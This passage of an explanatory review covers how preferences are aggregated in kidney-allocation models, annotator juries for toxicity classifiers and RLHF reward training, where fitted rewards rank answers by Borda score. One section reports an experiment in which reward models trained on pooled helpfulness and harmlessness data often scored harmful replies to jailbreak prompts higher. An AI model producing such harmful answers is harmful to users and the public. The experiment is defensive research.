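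Freedman then measured each recipient's place in the ranking drawn for the donor's pair, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median across simulations was 3.24 with the lottery, 3.66 with the fixed weights and 4.06 when the algorithm ignored the profiles. However, the lottery had some built-in advantage because it is designed to satisfy these same rankings.

### The same dilemma on different days

All these methods treat a survey answer as a settled preference. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by asking people the same questions again. Thirty people in one study and 82 in another each made 60 choices per session between pairs of kidney patients, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The studies repeated six of the pairs, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features so that people would be less likely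 to notice.

Almost everyone agreed on three of the six pairs. In the second study, people gave their own usual answer to these pairs at least 99 percent of the time, compared with 86, 86 and 88 percent for the three contested pairs. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to contested pairs about 10 to 18 percent of the time. This rate varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so some hardly ever changed their answer and others often did.

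Carelessness is unlikely to explain much of this, since the same people in the same sessions almost never changed their answers to the easy pairs. The second study also asked people to confirm every choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2 percent of trials. Answers changed more often for pairs that people found difficult or took longer over. A person with fixed weights and some random noise, as in the Moral Machine models, would show much the same pattern. But when Boerstler and colleagues fitted separate models to each session, the models' predictions differed significantly, which suggests that some people also changed how they decided.

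Instability also limits how accurate any model can be. If someone gives their usual answer to a contested pair 86 percent of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will still be wrong 14 percent of the time. If participants see each pair only once, a survey may record an unusual answer as the person's view. Boerstler and colleagues studied only individuals, so they do not say whether the changes would cancel out in a group's vote.

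### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same kind of choice, using two of the patient pairs from the stability study. Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers they saw. One thought that losing a parent was an enormous loss whether it happened to one child or two, and so considered only whether a patient had any dependents. Others ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

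When the choice was hard, some participants decided by a single feature, such as the years of life a transplant would add. Others counted points. One participant gave the first patient three points, for dependents, expected years of life and normal weight, and the second patient two points, for working hours and time on the waiting list. The importance of a feature could also depend on the patients' other features. Two participants cared about dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young, and another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

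Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then used them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their answers.

A linear model, like the weighted sum that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data, cannot represent most of this. It must give a second dependent the same weight as the first, and it cannot let one feature change the weight of another. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, have neither limitation. But Keswani and colleagues argue that a tree might need an infeasible number of rules to cover every moral situation, and that the rules would have to differ from person to person.

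The interviews are better evidence of how people explain their decisions than of how they make them, because people may give sensible-sounding reasons that did not determine their choice. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five strategies, many said that weighing features came closest to what they did, although none could give precise weights. This gives some support to the linear model, at least as an approximation.

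### Editing the features before adding them up

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that allows for thresholds and changing weights. It assumes people decide in two steps. First, they edit each feature of a patient with a rule of their own. For example, they might reduce the number of dependents to "some" or "none", ignore past crimes, or count each extra year of life a little less than the one before. Second, they combine the edited features with a fixed rule to pick a patient. The computer learns the editing rules from the person's past choices, while the researchers choose the combining rule in advance.

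The table compares two invented patients. The linear model gives 0.3 points per dependent, 0.1 per year of life gained and 0.1 per year of waiting. The threshold rule gives 1 point for having any dependents, 0.1 per year of life gained, and 0.5 for having waited more than six years.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 1 | 3 |
| Years of life gained | 12 | 10 |
| Years waiting | 7 | 5 |
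| Linear score | 0.3 + 1.2 + 0.7 = 2.2 | 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.4 |
| Threshold score | 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.7 | 1.0 + 1.0 + 0 = 2.0 |

The linear model picks B and the threshold rule picks A. If the Bradley-Terry formula converts score differences to probabilities, the linear model gives B a 55 percent chance of being chosen, and the threshold rule gives A a 67 percent chance. Lowering the linear weight for dependents below 0.2 would make the linear model pick A too. But then having one dependent instead of none would count for less than two extra years of life, whereas the person who uses the threshold rule treats it as equal to ten.

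Cousins and colleagues derive their model from axioms about the probability that a person chooses one patient over another:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other patient whom the person would reject in favour of the first with exactly that probability. This is a technical condition.
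- The effect of changing two features at once follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

The first three axioms imply that the person gives every patient a score and that only the difference between two scores matters. The fourth implies that this score is a sum of contributions, one from each feature. A contribution can follow any curve, including a step at a threshold. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is linear. A weaker version of the fourth axiom lets certain features change how the others count, as when dependents matter only for young patients.

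These axioms still exclude one habit seen in the interviews. Someone who only counts how many features favour each patient can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because counting features works like a majority vote. No single score per patient can reproduce this cycle. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes break their axioms and say that the axioms describe an idealised decision-maker. They also tested their model on five simulated people whose rules they had written themselves. It predicted four of them better than a linear model or a neural network did, but not the one who only counted features.

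### How much accuracy the finer model adds

To test the models on real people, Cousins and colleagues used the answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. After removing repeated pairs and unreliable sessions, they had 15 participants from the first study, with about 383 answers each, and 40 from the second, with about 330 each. They fitted each type of model to 70 percent of one person's answers, tested it on the other 30 percent, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives the average share of choices that each type predicted correctly.

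| Model of each individual | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% |
| Linear model (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network for the scores | 90% | 78% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% |

These scores measure how well the models predict individual choices. Cousins and colleagues did not combine the predictions into a group decision or check whether a group would have chosen differently.

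The two-step model clearly outperforms decision trees, but it leads the linear model by one percentage point in one study and ties with it in the other, while the standard deviations are about five or six points. The poor Bradley-Terry result in the second study does not count against the formula itself, since the linear model and this version of the two-step model also use it. The difference is the neural network that computes the scores.

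The small gain is surprising because half the interview participants used thresholds or similar transformations. One likely reason is that the features took only a few values. In the first study, patients had zero, one or two dependents, so a straight line could not be far off. Many randomly drawn pairs also have an obvious winner that any reasonable model would predict. On the simulated people, whose rules Cousins and colleagues based on habits reported in the interviews, the two-step model was right 89 percent of the time and the linear model 85 percent.

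Cousins and colleagues put more emphasis on another advantage of the two-step model, which is that people can interpret it. For one participant, its curves indicate that any number of dependents counts about the same, that past crimes hardly matter, and that extra years of life count only when a patient has no dependents. The linear model for the same person is almost as accurate, at 76 percent against 78 for the two-step model, but it shows only which features matter most.

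That small difference in accuracy cannot show that the participant thinks the way the curves suggest. The simulated people are a better test because their rules are known, and the learned curves matched those rules. Testing this with real people would require showing them their curves and asking whether they recognise themselves, and Cousins and colleagues say such studies are still needed.

### What language models do with the same dilemmas

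A hospital could also ask a language model whom to prefer instead of modelling individuals. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, dilemmas from earlier studies of human judgement. All nine date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may answer differently.

Like most people, the language models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. They were less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer. They also traded features off differently from people. When comparing the eight profiles from the 2020 survey, people generally put age before drinking habits but made exceptions, while the two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. On several of the contested pairs from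 the stability study, most language models favoured the patient most people had rejected.

People's answers also varied far more than any one language model's. Across 14 dilemmas, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority. When the researchers put the same dilemmas to each language model 60 times, between 0.2 and 6 percent of its answers differed from its most common choice. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model's answers should reflect the spread of human opinion, even though it is a single system and not a population, because hospitals would consult it again and again. That assumes a particular aggregation rule. A supporter of majority rule would want the same answer every time, and would object only where the model gave the minority's answer.

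The language models also rarely expressed indecision. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the dilemmas, but the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed some models' behaviour, but indecision remained rare.

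Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller open models on the choices of 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The models were trained on each person's first 30 answers and tested on predicting the last ten. When the only options were the two patients, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 54–58 percent to 69–77 percent. The best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, did no better than a simple decision tree trained on the same answers, which reached 78 percent.

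These figures are well below the 90 percent that Cousins and colleagues report, probably in part because the models were trained on different people's answers pooled together. The prompts described the two patients but not the person choosing, so a fine-tuned model makes the same prediction for everyone and must be wrong about someone when people disagree. The two experiments also used different people and different features, so the gap is not an exact measure of the effect of pooling. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues showed language models a few of a person's earlier answers, but this did not recover that person's preferences.

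Before fine-tuning, the four models never expressed indecision by choosing the coin flip. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60 percent of those cases the person had picked a patient. They also did not choose it in more than 75 percent of the cases in which the person had flipped the coin. A doctor would therefore learn little from a model's coin flip about whether people would be undecided between the same two patients.

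## Predicting a jury of annotators for online comments

The language models that Dickerson and colleagues trained on kidney choices gave the same prediction for everyone, and most software that filters online comments has the same limitation. A platform pays several people to label each comment as toxic or harmless, keeps the majority label, and trains a classifier to predict it. If three of five annotators find a comment harmless, the training data omits the views of the other two, even if both belong to the group that the comment mocks. Keeping all five labels does not solve the problem, because a classifier that gives one answer for everyone makes the fewest errors by giving the largest group's answer.

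In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed modelling every annotator separately and letting the developer choose whose predicted opinions count. They drew on the food charity's system, but their jurors are annotators from an existing dataset.

### How the system polls a jury

The system works much like a film recommender, which predicts a viewer's rating from that viewer's past ratings and those of similar people. But nobody has rated a new comment yet, so the system also uses the comment's text. A language model converts the text into a list of numbers that resembles the lists for similar comments. The system also learns a list of numbers for each annotator and for each group an annotator belongs to, such as an age band or a political affiliation. A neural network then predicts the annotator's rating from all these lists. The group lists help when an annotator has labelled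 few comments, and the annotator's own list captures how that person differs from the rest of the group.

The developer then describes who should fill each of, say, 12 jury seats. A seat can go to a named annotator, to any conservative, or to any Black woman. The system randomly draws annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries, and the verdict is the median of the 100 averages. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and Gordon and colleagues counted a verdict of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more as toxic.

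Suppose the predicted ratings of a joke about women drivers average 0.6 among the men in the dataset and 1.6 among the women. A jury of nine men and three women will typically average 0.85, so the joke stays up. With the same predictions, a jury of six men and six women will typically average 1.1, so the joke counts as toxic.

Individual juries vary around these figures. If five draws of the first jury averaged 0.6, 0.7, 0.85, 1.2 and 1.7, the median would be 0.85 and the joke would stay up, although the mean is 1.01. Taking the median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the outcome. The system also reports how many juries disagreed with the verdict, here two of the five, and can search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse it. In this example, giving two of the men's seats to women raises the typical average to 1.02.

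Averaging within each jury favours people with strong views. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and nine rate it 0, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic. The comment would stay up under a majority vote, which the system uses when the labels are categories instead of ratings. As with welfare scores, the ratings don't show whether the three jurors care more or just use the scale differently.

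### How accurate the predictions were

Gordon and colleagues used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments that Deepak Kumar and colleagues published in 2021. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment, and most annotators rated about 20 comments. When the ratings are reduced to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagree 35.9 percent of the time.

The researchers tested three models on 5,000 comments that were not in the training data. The table gives the average gap between the predicted rating and the annotator's actual rating.

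| What the model knows | Average error on the 0–4 scale |
|---|---|
| Text only (a population model) | 0.90 |
| Text and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and the annotator's identity | 0.61 |

Adding group attributes reduced the error by 0.09, and adding the annotator's identity reduced it by another 0.20. Gordon and colleagues did not test a model with identity but no group attributes, so their results don't show whether group attributes reduce the error when the model is also given the annotator's identity.

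Some of the gain from identity may reflect how people use the scale more than what they think about particular comments. Gordon and colleagues mention an earlier finding that a classifier predicts individual annotators far more accurately if it shifts its score up or down by a fixed amount for each person.

The population model was also much worse for some groups than for others. Its average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The full jury model's errors for the same groups were 0.62 and 0.65. A platform using the population model would therefore have misjudged Black annotators' reactions most, even though Black people are frequent targets of online harassment.

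Errors partly cancel when the system averages its predictions for several jurors. For 550 comments that ten annotators had rated, the jury model's average prediction for those ten people was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the population model. This was the researchers' closest check of a verdict against a real jury.

### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities, mainly on Discord and Reddit, to design a 12-person jury for an imaginary platform, and 16 of the designs were usable. The annotators behind an ordinary classifier trained on this dataset would be 74 percent White. Compared with those annotators, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the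 sample comments targeted.

On average, these juries reversed 13.6 percent of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The reversals were concentrated on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4 percent of the time about comments whose verdict changed and 37.2 percent about the rest.

The comparison changed both the mix of people and the type of model, from a population model to individual models, so the 13.6 percent is not purely an effect of who sat on the jury. A jury with the same make-up as the dataset would probably have reversed some decisions too, but Gordon and colleagues do not report how many. They did check the predictions for the kinds of jurors the moderators had asked for, and the average error fell from 1.05 with the ordinary classifier to 0.62.

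### Demographics compared with a person's own labels

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the test that *Jury Learning* left out. In *Beyond Demographics*, they trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

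When the model predicted how familiar annotators would rate new texts, the demographic attributes helped a little and the ID helped much more. Adding the attributes to the ID did not substantially improve the predictions further. When the annotators were new to the model, neither the attributes nor the ID improved the predictions more than negligibly over the text alone.

If the model had learned how, for example, older women tend to rate texts, the attributes should have helped with new annotators too. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains were mainly for people with a unique combination of attributes, with no consistent gain for common combinations. The model was using rare combinations to identify individual annotators. This may also explain part of the 0.09 that group attributes contributed in *Jury Learning*, since the annotators in that dataset have more than 2,500 different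 combinations of attributes.

An ID doesn't help a model predict the answers of a person it has never seen, but a few of that person's earlier answers do. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of a new rater's past ratings and asked it to predict the others. Past ratings significantly improved the predictions on their four large datasets, one of which was a sample of Kumar's. Demographics made a small and mostly insignificant difference, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

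Sorensen and colleagues also had a language model condense each person's ratings into a short description of that person's values. These descriptions kept more than 70 percent of the useful information in the ratings, and they generally worked best when combined with demographics. Demographics may not add anything to the full ratings, though, because they could be supplying information that the descriptions left out.

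Studies of other tasks had similar results. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts on other people's behaviour. Five of a user's own comments on similar matters were more useful than any type of personal information the user had disclosed, the most useful of which was demographics. The five comments also worked better than many or all of the user's posts. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), which simulates individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, demographics added little when the model already had a description of the person's values. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding attributes to a prompt can even reduce a language model's agreement with human annotators.

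*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. Using Kumar's toxicity data and a hate speech dataset, they trained a model to give similar representations to annotators who label alike, based on each annotator's full combination of attributes. They scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the comments a person calls toxic and flags few others. Their model scored 0.645 on toxicity, while a text-only model trained on majority labels scored 0.486.

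Most of that lead depends on the component that reads the text. When RoBERTa replaced it, the demographic model still beat the text-only model on toxicity, 0.645 to 0.613, but its lead on hate speech, 0.710 to 0.702, was smaller than the variation between training runs. The same annotators could also appear in both the training and the test data, so rare combinations of attributes may again have identified individual annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin's model did better than one that learns a separate output for each annotator, but they note that about 20 labels per person are too few for that design. They did not test the more economical annotator representations that *Jury Learning* uses.

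Demographics have added little when researchers have enough of a person's own labels and a model that can use them. But Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions, while annotator IDs made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

The original jury model has had mixed results in later tests. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it with a newer language model and compared it with several rivals on five datasets. It often came second, but it did much worse on Kumar's toxicity data, where it had first succeeded. This is possibly because only 40 percent of annotators there appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85 percent in the other datasets, so the model often had no personal history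 to use. Xu and colleagues' own system, which uses demographics to help choose which of several small networks makes each prediction, did best on that dataset. However, the differences on toxicity largely disappeared when they averaged the predictions for each comment, so a model can be worse at predicting individuals and still give a similar group average.

Researchers now also predict individual annotators without building a special model. Teams in the competition *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) had to predict how particular annotators would label a text. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* by putting examples in a language model's prompt. When they added up the predictions, they got competitive estimates of how opinion was divided.

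### Stereotypes, thin data and the choice of jurors

Filling jury seats by race or gender can encourage people to assume that members of a group think alike. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system models individuals, shows where each juror's opinion falls within their group's range, and reports how often juries with the same composition disagree. They concede that a single verdict can hide disagreement within a group.

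Demographic seats can matter even though demographics predict individuals poorly, because a difference too small to predict one person's rating can still change a jury's average. Suppose one group's ratings of a comment average 0.9 and another's average 1.1, while individuals in both range from 0 to 4. Knowing someone's group barely helps predict that person's rating. But if the threshold for removal lies between the two averages, juries drawn entirely from the first group would tend to leave the comment up, and juries drawn entirely from the second would tend to remove it.

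A developer could also assign jury seats by outlook instead of demographics. Sorensen and colleagues clustered raters by their values, and these clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. In two datasets, two clusters captured more than half of the useful information about raters. In the sample of Kumar's data, even eight clusters captured much less, so a few seats for typical outlooks would not represent those annotators well.

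Small groups are a practical problem. For example, the test data in *Jury Learning* included only 54 Hispanic conservative men. The system will not fill a seat if too few annotators fit the description, and Gordon and colleagues advise collecting more data when this happens. In the moderators' study, they had to drop an average of 4 percent of the requested juror types for this reason, which excluded some of the rare combinations that an explicit jury is supposed to include.

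More labels of the same kind might not be enough. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that datasets usually assign comments to annotators at random, so members of a small group may rarely see comments that attack them. They recommend having all annotators label a shared set of disputed comments. Xu and colleagues tried filling gaps with ratings from language models told to adopt a demographic persona. The best model predicted politeness ratings less accurately than always guessing the average. Adding such ratings to the training data helped on only some datasets, and Xu and colleagues warn against using them as a substitute for people.

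Whoever chooses the jury also has a lot of power over the verdict. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform might blame the jury for decisions the platform made. They answer that every classifier already has an implicit jury, which developers seldom examine, and that an explicit one is easier to challenge. They want platforms to publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try alternatives.

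Publishing the final jury would not show how the developer arrived at it. Three of the moderators said they had considered whether a group was likely to call a comment toxic when other groups did, which comes close to choosing jurors for their verdict. The search for the smallest change to a jury that reverses its decision makes choosing jurors this way easier. Critics can use the search to see how fragile a verdict is, but a developer can also use it to find a respectable-looking jury that gives the answer the platform wants.

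## How reward training turns annotators' disagreement into a vote

A developer who uses jury learning has to decide whose opinions count, but developers who train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback usually skip that decision. They fit one reward model to all their annotators' pooled comparisons, so the fitting procedure determines how their disagreements are resolved. In the simplest case, the reward model ranks the answers exactly as a Borda count would.

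### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts from a base model, a language model that can already answer prompts. Developers collect annotators' choices between pairs of answers and fit the reward model r(x, y) to those choices. One way to build a reward model is to replace a language model's last layer with a layer that outputs a single number.

The fitting uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues applied to kidney patients. In terms of scores, the chance that an annotator prefers y to z is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 percent chance.

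Each recorded comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) to the total loss, where d is the score of the answer the annotator chose minus the score of the other one. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total, which also makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

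In the last stage, developers train the language model to earn high rewards but penalise it for moving away from the base model, because the reward model is unreliable for answers unlike those that annotators judged. Halpern and colleagues write the goal as the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the base model's. A large β therefore means a weak penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, each answer's probability would be proportional to its probability under the base model times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward.

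Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that aims at the same optimum. It fits the language model's probabilities to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Why the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed what this procedure does when annotators disagree. They assume that annotators compare every pair of candidate answers equally often, that data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score at all. The underlying equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s. For a single prompt, the proof has four steps:

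1. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The total loss is the sum of P(y, z) · log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) over all ordered pairs of different answers.
2. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For every answer y, this gives Σσ(r(y) − r(z)) = ΣP(y, z), where both sums run over the other answers z. The right side is the average number of answers that an annotator ranks below y, which is y's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The left side is the reward model's prediction of that number.
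3. Add ½ to both sides, as if y also competed against itself. The left side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the answers, including y. The function f is now the same for every answer.
4. Every term of f rises as t rises, so f does too. One answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

If everyone prefers one answer to all the others, the loss has no minimum, because raising that answer's score further above the rest always reduces the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order of the answers.

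For the group of 51 and 49, for example, we can fix A's reward at 0 because only differences between rewards matter. The best fit then gives B a reward of about 0.71 and C a reward of about −0.80.

| Comparison | Annotators | Fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 51% | 33% |
| A preferred to C | 51% | 69% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model gives each answer only one number, so it cannot match all three percentages. Instead, it matches each answer's total. In both columns, A's two percentages add up to 102 and B's add up to 149. As a result, the reward model predicts that B comfortably beats A, although A is the majority's favourite.

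Larger majorities can lose as well. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6. An answer that a share p of annotators rank first can lose a Borda count among m answers whenever p is below (m − 1)/m. With ten answers, even one that 89 percent of annotators rank first can lose, and a language model can produce far more than ten.

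Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring wide acceptance over strong support. Someone who wants compromise will welcome that, but the traditional complaint is that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

The result also depends on which answers the annotators compare. If some candidates appear more often than others, the reward follows a weighted Borda score, in which frequent opponents count for more. In the group of 51 and 49, B beats A whenever C makes up more than 2 percent of the candidates. According to the Stanford course notes, it also matters who judges which pairs. If only the 49 compared A with C, the data would show a unanimous preference for C over A.

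### Taking the majority first

Developers often collect several labels for a pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland's. After the majority vote, an answer either wins or loses each comparison outright, so its Borda score becomes the number of head-to-head contests it wins, which is how Copeland's rule ranks answers. In the group of 51 and 49, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A gets the highest reward.

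Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but taking the majority discards the margins, so a vote of 51 to 49 counts the same as 99 to 1. In the cyclical group from earlier, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each answer wins one contest, so all three get the same reward. Training on the individual labels would put B first.

Training on individual labels may also respect majorities. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates nearly all the basic axioms of social choice. They argue that the conflict disappears under mild conditions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the condition is that a single evaluator labels each comparison. Reward training then follows pairwise majorities and picks the Condorcet winner.

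The condition is realistic, since developers often generate new answers for each comparison and show them to one person. It helps because a single label, like a majority vote, records which answer won but not by how much. But on its own it can only ensure that the reward respects the recorded labels, and each label reflects only one person's judgment. If a different randomly chosen member of the 51 and 49 judged each of the three pairs, the labels would put A first 26 percent of the time and B first 49 percent of the time, and would form a cycle in the remaining 25 percent. With many similar answers and one label for each pair, a reward model that scores similar answers alike would in effect pool the labels again, which would bring back the Borda count.

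Sometimes there is no majority ranking because the majority's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but the proof, like the earlier results on random rankings, applies to a hypothetical population.

### Differences that the data leave out

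Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator received, and passing moods or errors. A reward model fitted to these choices has to average over the hidden context.

They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 users each lose 1 point of welfare when the chatbot mentions the grants, and the other 20 each gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants raises total welfare by 320 points, but 80 of the 100 users prefer a response without them, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

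The two criteria can also diverge when the majority in every pair prefers the answer with the higher total welfare. This happens in version 2 of the welfare table for the 51 and 49, where the reward model still puts B above A. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of total welfare from pooled comparisons, however many it has. They also found that the fitted reward gives the same order as average welfare if the hidden differences act like random noise that is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. That condition may fit tired annotators, but it does not fit the students, whose differences concern one particular topic.

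The researchers tested for this problem on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Half of its comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on both halves has no information about which question the annotator was answering. The researchers gave the model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer higher.

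Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that is helpful but dangerous gets a wide range because the two kinds of annotator disagree about it. Developers can then judge each answer by the bottom of its range, for which this experiment used the 1st percentile.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Identifies the more helpful answer |
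|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52% | 73% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 4% | 50% |
| Ordinary, both | 25% | 68% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the average | 32% | 66% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the 1st percentile | 13% | 66% |

Estimating a range helped only after the researchers also changed how they used it. Judging answers by the bottom of the range is a cautious aggregation rule. It comes close to giving each objective a veto, which makes sense when an answer explains how to build a weapon. If the hidden difference is between people rather than objectives, the same rule could let a small group block any answer it strongly dislikes.

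Developers can also use the range to detect that something is missing. For one version of the model, the visible text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the two were combined. A drop like that is a reason to look for a cause. In the students' case, developers would still have to find out, perhaps by asking, who has a low income before they could act on it.

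### Near-duplicate answers

Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, and a Borda count treats each version as another opponent. In the cyclical group, B narrowly wins the Borda count, with 110 points to 105 for A. Adding a paraphrase of B can make A the winner, even if nobody changes their mind about A, B or C. If people are evenly split on which version of B reads better, A rises to 170 points because it beats both versions by 65 to 35. Each version of B gets 160 points, and C gets 110.

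In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard reward training has this weakness and designed a version without it. Their method represents answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. Each answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. A near-duplicate therefore takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles.

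In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, the space is a square with answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. They proved that if people's preferences change smoothly across the space, adding a close enough copy barely changes any of the rewards.

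They also tried the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions about romance got the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art overtook them when the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the averages. The researchers built this dataset to show the problem, and they do not claim to know how often it arises in practice.

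The weighted method still depends on how similarity between answers is measured. Two replies that differ only in the word "not" may lie close together in the space, though readers would hardly call them duplicates. The weights also depend on the boundaries of the space, which the developers choose. Some opponents therefore still count for more than others, but because of the developers' choices about geometry instead of accidents of sampling.

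### When the reward model is too simple

The Borda result assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes every score from the same parameters. Improving the fit for one pair can worsen it for another. As a result, the reward model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

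Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example that needs only one annotator. With numbers filled in, it has three answers described by two features: a is (1, 0), b is (0, 0) and c is (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator weights the features 0.5 and 1, so she scores a at 0.5, c at 0.05 and b at 0, and prefers them in that order.

Suppose the reward model is also a weighted sum, but the squares of its two weights must add up to 1. Weights proportional to the annotator's, about (0.45, 0.89), would order all three answers correctly with a total loss of 1.68. Weights of about (0.998, 0.06) wrongly put b above c but reduce the loss to 1.34. They widen a's lead over both other answers, which lowers the loss by more than the mistake raises it. The loss depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, and a differs from the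 others much more than they differ from each other.

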